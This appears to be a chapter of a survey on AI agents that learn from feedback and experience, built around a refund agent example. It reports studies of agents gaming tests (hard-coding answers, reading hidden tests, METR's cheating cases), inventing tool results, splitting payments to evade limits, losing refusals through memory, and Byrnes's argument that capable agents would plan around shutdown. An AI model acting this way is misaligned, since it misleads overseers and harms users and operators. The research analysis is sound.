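Suppose the shop also has a dashboard that scores the agent automatically by the share of refunds paid within a day.

| | Example | Effect of more trials |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback on the requirement** | The interface accepts permitted and forbidden payments alike. | The agent's beliefs stay where they started. |
| **Biased feedback** | On the dashboard, a forbidden instant payment scores 1 and a correct bank transfer scores 0. | The agent becomes more certain that instant payment is right. |
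| **Feedback the agent can influence** | The dashboard counts a refund as paid once the agent marks it "paid". | The agent may learn to mark refunds early. |

Unlike the random rejections in earlier sections, bias does not average out over many requests. An agent that knows the dashboard ignores the refund limit can allow for the bias, but one that relies on the score will learn the wrong rule.

When the agent can influence its score, the operator needs a second measurement that the agent can't access. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which a separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent never sees. The agent can read the scorer in its own workspace and, in some settings, edit it. Making the scorer read-only blocks only one way to influence the score. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents can't edit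 the scorer, but their files contain the correct answers to the public test, and only an instruction forbids them from using those answers directly.

### Faster learning, faster error

Suppose the agent at first sends every refund between 100 and 200 euros by bank transfer. After each one, it moves 5% of the remaining way towards paying all of them instantly, which the dashboard rewards. Over 20 such refunds, it makes about 7 forbidden instant payments. An agent that moves 30% of the way each time makes about 17. Faster adaptation would produce more correct payments if the dashboard were right, but here it does more harm and leaves less time for anyone to intervene.

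Searching harder for a high score also makes an agent more likely to submit an answer that the scorer overrates. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a mistake that the scorer rates above everything else. An agent that submits its first answer makes the mistake 1% of the time, but one that writes 100 answers and submits the highest-scoring one makes it 63% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification. It also points out that an incomplete score isn't always harmful, since it may still rank the available options correctly.

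*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of methods that select answers using a flawed score, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as the selection follows the score more closely. The proposed remedy is to follow the score less closely, for example by comparing fewer answers. However, finding the best point to stop requires some information about true quality, which a deployed agent lacks.

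### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen during training, but Alexander Pan and colleagues drew attention in 2024 to a form that occurs in use, with the weights fixed. As *LCO* (2026) sets out the idea, an agent may refine its outputs or its strategy as it sees the results of its actions. In-context reward hacking occurs when

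$$R_h(\tau_t) > R_h(\tau_1) \quad\text{but}\quad R_s(\tau_t) < R_s(\tau_1),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record up to step $t$, $R_h$ its helpfulness and $R_s$ its safety. The agent gets better at completing the task and worse at respecting its limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of agents that process their own earlier outputs and become more toxic to attract engagement on social media.

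The refund agent could do the same with an up-to-date interface. After a payment of 150 euros is rejected, it might try two payments of 75 euros and find that both are accepted. The customer gets the money at once, but the agent has evaded the limit, and if the harness saves this success, later sessions start with the same workaround.

### Following wrong tests

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models react to false feedback on programs. For each of 184 programming problems, they picked two tests and swapped the expected results. To pass, a program that should double a number might have to turn 2 into 10 and 5 into 4. The other tests stayed correct. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. A correct program fails only the two false tests, so all the feedback on it is wrong and the best response is to leave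 it unchanged.

All six models got worse over successive revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining, whereas it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test, then undo the change when a correct test contradicted it. For most models, the most frequent error was concluding that they had misread the problem and then solving a different one. This may be an honest mistake rather than an attempt to game the tests, but it still leaves the user with a broken program.

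Here the models had the evidence they needed, because the problem description contradicted the false tests, but they gave too much weight to the newest feedback.

Training can make this worse. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the number of revisions flagged as reward hacking rose from 229 to 855 for the small model Qwen3 8B, and about half of the 855 hard-coded the expected answer. When Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training, the number fell to 85, and the success rate at the final turn was 50.5%, compared with 41.4% without these examples. But the model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with ordinary feedback, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on any feedback, which also slows adaptation when the feedback is correct.

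### Passing the visible tests

In other experiments the feedback is correct but incomplete. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The measure is

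$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the two pass rates.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden tests revealed large differences. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden test results was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size was only a rough predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$). Further rounds of revision didn't remove the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse.

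Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling anything. But an agent also produces a gap if it tries to connect its features and fails, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability were a major cause. The gap is better evidence of how far visible scores overstate the quality of an agent's work than of how often agents cheat.

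*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked for cheating more directly by giving agents programming problems in an environment where it was easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files. Both Codex and Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Reading the code therefore seems to be a better way to identify cheating than running hidden tests, which also catch honest failures.

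### One model, horizons of 11 and 270 hours

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can run.

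METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model tested on the same harness, and its estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

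| Detected cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks. If METR caught all the cheating, the horizon for honest work probably lies between the lowest and highest figures, but undetected cheating would inflate even the lowest. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

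Learning curves based on scores have the same weakness. If an agent discovers on its tenth attempt how to read the hidden tests, its score jumps just as it would if it had understood the task.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly would produce the same test results. METR argues that ruling out hidden misbehaviour requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

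### Letting users adjust the reward

Despite these problems, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. In their view, experts who judge an action before seeing its results reject good ideas they fail to appreciate, which limits how good the agent can become. They prefer "grounded" rewards, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a fitness assistant. They also see a safety benefit, because an agent that learns from experience, unlike a fixed system, can adjust when equipment breaks or society changes.

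Silver and Sutton recognise that a single measured signal may not match what a user wants. They propose a system in which the agent learns from signals in its environment at the lower level. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, which changes how the reward function selects and combines those signals. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning, and users could correct a bad reward before it did too much damage. They don't claim that this guarantees alignment.

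This proposal brings human correction back, so the agent is autonomous only between users' reports. But Silver and Sutton never set out to remove people entirely, and correcting a reward takes far less work than correcting each action. If the shop's owner changed the dashboard once to penalise instant payments above 100 euros, that change would cover about 440 of the next 1,000 requests.

The greater difficulty is that the right person has to notice the problem. Customers who receive a forbidden refund within a day will probably be satisfied, so their reports would share the dashboard's bias. If the owner checks the accounts once a week and the shop gets ten requests a day, the agent could make about 31 forbidden payments before anyone corrects the reward. An agent that learns to please its users can also influence their reports, for example by telling them a delayed refund has already gone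 out.

Steven Byrnes (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that if every reward function the system can choose from leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, user feedback only selects among bad options. He also argues that a sufficiently capable agent would expect people to edit its reward or shut it down, and would plan around them. Byrnes supports the first claim with examples rather than a proof, and acknowledges that he may have misread a brief proposal. His argument concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He expects the usual cycle of finding and fixing bad rewards to keep working for some time before such agents exist.

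The two-level design is therefore a reasonable way to reduce how often humans correct an agent like the one that pays refunds. How rare correction can safely become depends on how much damage a wrong reward does before someone notices, which Silver and Sutton do not estimate.

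## How accumulated experience weakens safety behaviour

An agent can also become less safe even when its feedback is accurate and every task it learns from is harmless. Suppose a refund agent should refuse one request in 50 because it is fraudulent. The harness saves successful cases and counts a case as successful when the interface accepts a payment, so it never saves a justified refusal. After 1,000 requests, the agent's memory contains hundreds of examples of paying and none of refusing. Even if the harness saved every case, three cases picked at random would include no refusal 94% of the time.

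Training an agent on its experience can also weaken its refusals. Developers usually teach models to refuse harmful requests late in training, and later updates change the same weights. If the agent then trains only on refund requests it should approve, an update can make it less likely to refuse improper ones without lowering its reward.

### Training on harmless problems

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in four places where an agent can store what it learns: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps the harness follows to produce an answer).

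To test the effect of changing the weights, the study compared models before and after training with a method called Absolute Zero. The model invents programming problems, solves them, and earns a reward if running the code confirms its answer. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 400 harmful requests, and how often they refused 160 requests for malicious software.

| Starting model | Safe responses, before → after | Refusals to write malicious software, before → after |
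|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that the 7B-Coder model had generated. When they instead trained the starting model to imitate the correct solutions, its rate of safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. They suggest that optimisation pressure may be the main cause of the decline. The comparison shows that training on harmless data is enough to reduce safety, and that the size of the reduction depends on the training method. It doesn't show which feature of the method is responsible. Base models normally haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the decline in their safety is weak evidence that self-training erodes refusal.

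SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, its rate of unsafe completions on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it inserted a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, which it had refused to do before training. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since an agent that completes few tasks of any kind also completes few harmful ones, and SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one word processor rose from 4.4% to 31.8%. But Shao and colleagues also found that it intended something unsafe more often in most categories, which greater skill doesn't explain.

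### Memories of solved tasks

Memory can make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software. Shao and colleagues then had it work through 50 ordinary programming problems three times and save the strategies it found. With these strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%. The share of harmful requests it carried out (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The saved strategies also raised its success rate on programming problems from 46% to 60%.

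The before-and-after tests also used different prompts. The first prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the second also encouraged it to use its memories to complete the task. That encouragement might have reduced refusals even if the memories had been empty.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and used better controls. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either 812 on simulated websites or 269 in a simulated household. They then received harmful requests, such as to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The table gives attack success rates without experience and with procedures saved by Agent Workflow Memory.

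| Model | Web, BrowserART (100 tests) | Web, Agent-SafetyBench (657 tests) | Household (269 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
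| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Chance could explain some of the individual increases, but it is unlikely to explain increases in all 21.

Zhao and colleagues had people review the cases where experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had applied either a general procedure, such as opening something and placing an object in it, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the answer. Experience had made the agent more competent in these cases, rather than less cautious, because it could now complete a harmful plan that it had previously failed to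 carry out.

### Content or length?

Memories also lengthen the context, which could make a model lose track of its safety instructions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with a wordier version of the agent's instructions, about as long as the memories. They used ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons as the agent works. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 in BrowserART succeeded 48% of the time without experience, 64% with it, and 49% with the longer instructions. Across five models and two sets of tests, the longer instructions changed the attack success rate by between −3.3 and +3 points, while experience raised it by 2.6 to 16 points.

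Length alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of safety, at least for additions as short as the three lessons the agent received at each step. However, the memories came with added text, which in the household prompts included an instruction to discuss each memory and then take action. The longer instructions had no such sentence, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of how the prompt introduced them.

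Agents that retrieved more lessons per step also generally had higher attack success rates, even though each lesson was harmless on its own. Attack success rose sharply over the first tasks and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose slowly from about 52% to just over 55%.

### Adding refusals to the memory

If agents become less safe because their memories contain only examples of carrying out tasks, adding examples of refusal should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlling what the agent remembered about the harmful ones. In one version it remembered only refusing them, in another only carrying them out, and in a third some of each.

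Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made agents less safe over time, with attacks succeeding more often. Memories of refusing largely prevented this increase, even when the agent also remembered carrying out some harmful tasks. The agents used the same memory system throughout, so this is further evidence that the content of memories matters.

But agents that remembered refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks. Agents with mixed memories generally fell in between, taking more harmful actions than agents that remembered only refusals but also completing more harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lost tasks to excessive refusal. After a fraudulent claim for a lost parcel, the refund agent might similarly learn to turn down honest customers whose parcels are lost. A second possible cause is that the agent retrieved only three lessons at a time, so a lesson about refusing could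 displace one about how to do the task. Counting refusals of harmless requests would show how much each cause contributes.

### Refunds that nobody requested

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memory. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past satisfaction scores favoured a bad action. Each memory contained three successes, three failures and the success rate of every available action. In a customer service case, refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time, and explaining the shop's policy had satisfied them 2% of the time. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. In a medical case, earlier patients had complained about needless hospital visits, and the same model told a person with a gunshot wound to the chest to rest and breathe deeply.

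The table shows how many responses in one run an automatic judge labelled unsafe. People who checked the same responses disagreed with the judge on at most two per model.

| Model | Sales (of 10) | Service (of 10) | Medicine (of 10) | Finance (of 10) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
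| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without memories, no model gave an unsafe response, even though the prompt still defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The goal alone was therefore not enough to cause the failures. Models resisted misleading memories more often in finance, where the requests could involve crimes such as stealing from a grandmother. More capable models were not always more resistant, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

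The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so these results can't show how often ordinary use would produce such memories. A separate simulation suggests that ordinary use can produce them. Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and was tested on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds, and its safety collapsed in the test at round 60. The evidence is limited because each test had only ten requests and a language model supplied the ratings. The rating instructions in the paper's appendix also describe a buyer who gives high scores only to sellers who lie, so it is unclear how the simulated customers judged refunds.

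In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool, so the right response was to report the failure. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of tasks when it had no memories and in 70% when it had memories of plans for earlier tasks. Qwen3-Coder-480B's rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each increase is only three tasks and could easily be chance. If the effect is real, memories of past work could make an agent more likely to hide an unannounced change by inventing a result.

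### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes its own tools can carry a mistake from one task to the next. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to find names and phone numbers in customer data. It later used the tool to anonymise medical records, but left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

In a larger test, eight models each attempted 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but had a security risk. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The test did not compare them with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so it shows that agents often write or use tools unsafely, but not that reusing a tool makes them less safe.

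Agents can also adopt tools from elsewhere. Researchers hid malicious code in open-source projects, then asked six models to package the projects as tools. The prompt told the models to rely mainly on each project's description rather than its code, and even the best model, Qwen3-235B, rejected only 7.28% of the projects. When the researchers added a request to check for safety, Qwen3-235B rejected 69.0%. The first result is therefore mostly evidence that agents don't look for hidden dangers unprompted, and only weak evidence about the effects of experience.

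To study workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that repeatedly changes an agent's sequence of steps and keeps the changes that improve its scores. After 20 rounds on harmless programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But its refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow generated three answers and chose one. This looked harmless, but it can make refusals rare even if the model is as cautious as before. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, a workflow that chooses any attempt over a refusal would refuse only 4.8% of the time, because all three answers would have to be refusals. In practice, three answers to the same request tend to agree, so this probably explains only part of the drop in refusals. The selection step can also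 make the chosen answers more harmful. In one case, it rejected two programs that only simulated contacting an attacker's server and chose one that would actually contact it.

### Risk as the memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an office assistant becomes less safe as it stores more messages. Counting its mistakes over time would be misleading, because the messages it handles can also change. When tested on the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company, even an assistant without memory accumulated mistakes, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

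The study therefore used the same 40 test messages throughout, giving them to the assistant after every 200 stored messages without letting it store the tests. It compared eight kinds of memory on real Enron emails and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office. A violation counted as memory-induced if the assistant answered unsafely with memory but safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

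The rate of such violations on the artificial streams rose to between 30% and 50% for memories that searched widely through old messages, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% for a memory limited to recent messages. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at 5% to 15%, but also rose. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect for some memories but didn't remove the trend, so the stored content mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

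Some violations came from combining individually harmless messages. In one example, two emails offered different employees severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory summarised these amounts as a range for European staff, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

These rates overstate the risk in normal use. The main test set contained only messages on which at least one memory had caused a violation in a trial run. A random set of messages showed the same trend at lower rates. The automatic judge also raised many false alarms. In a check of 855 pairs of answers, people confirmed only half of the 161 violations it attributed to memory.

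Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors can't create a false trend because they don't depend on how much the assistant has stored. But at least one kind of error may depend on it. The judge sometimes mistook a student's own records for someone else's, and it had more chances to do so when the assistant had stored more records.

The human check avoids the problem, although it measures the overall effect of memory rather than the trend. People judged 9.7% of the answers without memory unsafe (83 of 855), compared with 20.7% of those with memory (177). The judge's errors therefore don't fully explain the increase, though the difference may not be the same size for ordinary messages.

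The researchers also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep notes in plain text files. In each of 20 tests, the agent's notes included a routine that would expose a password if the agent followed it uncritically. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes about ordinary software work. Leaks became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and software, with the smallest increase for Claude Opus 4.6 and the largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in 10% of tests with one program and 30% with another, a difference of only four tests. Because the passwords were unique strings, a text search could detect the leaks without a judge.

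Here the dangerous note stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. The extra length may have distracted the agent from its safety instructions, or the many notes about settings and services may have made handling passwords seem routine. The researchers think both contributed, but separating the two effects would require a control with notes on unrelated subjects. The result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose length control matched the length of only a few short lessons.

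### Partial recovery

Clearing an agent's memory should restore its earlier safety if its weights haven't changed, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned. Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety without losing those benefits by adding a sentence to the prompt or, if the weights had changed, by briefly training the model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour.

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the remedy |
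|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Qwen2.5-7B-Base) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The sentence added for memory told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. It restored about a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent still solved 60% of the programming problems. In the cases with misleading satisfaction scores, the same approach reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. The loss of safety can therefore be partly reversed without giving up the gains, but none of these simple remedies reversed it fully.

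It is unclear how much of this applies to the newest agents. The largest losses of refusals in these studies came from Qwen models that are now at least a generation old, while the most recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were included only in the 20 password tests. Those tests suggest that stronger models lose less safety as their notes accumulate, but they don't show that these models lose none. All three studies measured safety in researcher-built tests, so they don't estimate how often accumulated experience causes harm in real use.

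## Safeguards that work without a human, and what they can guarantee

An operator who leaves a learning agent unattended can't count on it to stay cautious, because even harmless experience can weaken its refusals. Other safeguards have to limit what the agent can do, or test the agent's new lessons before it relies on them. How much they can guarantee depends largely on what the operator knew before the agent started work.

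### Dangers that trial and error can't reveal safely

Suppose the payment service permanently closes the account of any shop that sends a payment above a secret fraud threshold. The refund agent can find its refund limit by bisection because a rejected request does little harm. It can't search for the fraud threshold this way, because the first payment above it closes the account.

A more capable agent has the same problem. An untried action may be the best choice in one possible world and a catastrophe in another, even though both worlds have looked identical so far. An agent that tries it with probability $q$ causes the catastrophe with probability $q$ in the second world and misses the benefit with probability $1-q$ in the first. If an agent has no prior knowledge and can recognise a danger only by causing it, the only sure way to avoid that danger is never to try anything new.

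Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Such an algorithm's average loss per trial can shrink to zero while a catastrophe becomes almost certain. If the risk of losing the account is 1 in 101 on the first request, 1 in 102 on the second, and so on, it falls to 1 in 1,000 by request 900, but the account has only a 10% chance of surviving all 900 requests.

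Plaut and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ causes no catastrophe at trial $t$. The agent never observes these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This holds even when the mentor's answer for one situation is almost as safe in similar situations.

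The outlook is better if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of trials on which it asks for help can then fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that also pursue rewards, which mostly follow a default algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. However, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If the shop changed its rules, the agent would keep applying the mentor's old answers, and nothing it observed would prompt it to ask again.

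Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reach a similar conclusion by studying agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. Any event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either eventually happens or becomes permanently impossible. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

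This theorem does not apply to an agent with a less ambitious goal. Cohen and colleagues' own agent leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run. Before the agent starts, an operator can also use the theorem's second possibility by making a disaster impossible.

### What the operator can supply beforehand

Some methods keep to safety limits that the agent doesn't know at first, without asking anyone for help. According to Plaut and colleagues, two leading examples assume that the agent starts with a safe policy, returns periodically to a fresh start, and can observe how unsafe its actions were. For the refund agent, prior knowledge could take the following forms:

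| Prior knowledge | Example | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe action | Bank transfers have never put the account at risk. | A new rule may make them unsafe. |
| Reversible steps | The shop can recall a payment within an hour. | Someone or something must notice the mistake within the hour. |
| A spending cap | The bank stops instant payments after 1,000 euros a day. | The agent can still make wrong payments below the cap. |

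The cap is the safeguard that depends least on the agent's beliefs, because it limits instant payments to a total of 7,000 euros a week even if the agent misunderstands every rule. Relying on reversibility requires more care, because recalling a payment recovers the money but doesn't restore the trust of a customer who has already spent it.

### Learning a rule and proving it

An agent can find the refund limit in six noise-free requests, but showing that it rarely makes mistakes takes far longer. Suppose its error rate is $p$ and its trials are independent. It then gets through $n$ trials without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5% for an agent whose error rate is exactly 1%:

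$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The agent therefore needs 299 trials without an error, or 2,995 for an error rate below 0.1%. At ten requests a day, the first takes a month and the second ten months. A single error raises the first requirement to 473 trials, and even an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making an error within 299 trials.

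If the rules change every 200 trials, an agent can't gather enough evidence before the next change. An agent with no errors in 200 trials has shown only that its error rate is below about 1.5%, and the next change may invalidate that result. The agent could perhaps run 2,995 trials in an afternoon on a test copy of the interface, but they would establish its error rate only on the copy.

The numbers 6 and 299 differ because the calculations rest on different assumptions. The six-request search relies on the assumptions that there is a single limit among 64 amounts and that every reply is correct. If both are true, the search also proves what the limit is. The 299-trial calculation requires no assumptions about how the agent makes its decisions.

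Knowing which cases a change affects helps in the same way. Refunds below 100 euros follow the same rule under both limits, so the agent's earlier successes on them still count as evidence. But after a silent change, the agent would first have to establish that those refunds are unaffected.

### Conservative bandits

A less demanding guarantee is that the agent won't do much worse than a known alternative while it learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to experiment but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their agent chooses between a default option with average reward $\mu_0$ and $K$ alternatives with unknown average rewards. After every trial $t$, it has to satisfy

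$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $I_s$ is the option it chose at trial $s$ and $\alpha$ is the share of the default's reward that it may lose. The difference between the two sides is the agent's budget for experiments.

Suppose an accepted instant payment is worth 1, a rejected one 0, and a bank transfer 0.6 because the customer has to wait. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each transfer adds 0.06 to the budget, and a rejected instant payment uses up 0.54. The agent must therefore make nine transfers before it can try one instant payment that might be rejected.

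Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes each choice as follows:

1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each option.
2. It selects the option with the highest upper end, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm would.
3. It calculates the lowest plausible budget after that choice.
4. If this budget is not negative, it makes the choice. Otherwise it takes the default.

With high probability, the constraint holds throughout. Over $n$ trials, the regret is at most of the order

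$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The second term is the price of caution. It doubles when the permitted loss halves, but over a long run it becomes small compared with the first term. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The guarantee assumes that average rewards stay fixed. Suppose instant payments succeed 90% of the time for 1,000 requests, which leaves a budget of $900 - 540 = 360$, and then the limit changes so that they all fail. The constraint would allow 666 failures in a row before the total fell too low. The algorithm would make at least 500 of them, because its average for instant payments would not fall to the 0.6 of a bank transfer until then. An operator could reduce this danger by applying the constraint only to recent requests, so that older successes stop offsetting new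 failures, but the original proof would no longer apply.

Wu and colleagues also give a version that allows the alternatives' rewards to change at any time. It uses the rewards the agent has received instead of estimates, and the constraint still holds as long as the default's reward is known and fixed. But the budget can still build up during good periods, and the regret guarantee compares the agent only with the best single option over the whole run. If the best option changes halfway through, an agent can meet this standard while adapting slowly.

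Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers decisions that depend on the case at hand, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers tasks with several steps. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the agent's reward has to stay close to the default's in every round, so the agent can't use earlier gains to offset a bad round. The method still assumes that the default's reward is known and that the rule linking actions to rewards never changes.

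### Testing a new policy on old records

An operator may also want evidence that a new policy is good before the agent uses it at all. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, obtain it from records of earlier behaviour. The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It sets aside four-fifths of the records for a final test.
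2. It uses the remaining fifth to find one promising policy.
3. It estimates from the test records how well that policy would have performed.
4. It releases the policy only if a lower confidence bound on this performance reaches $\rho_-$. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

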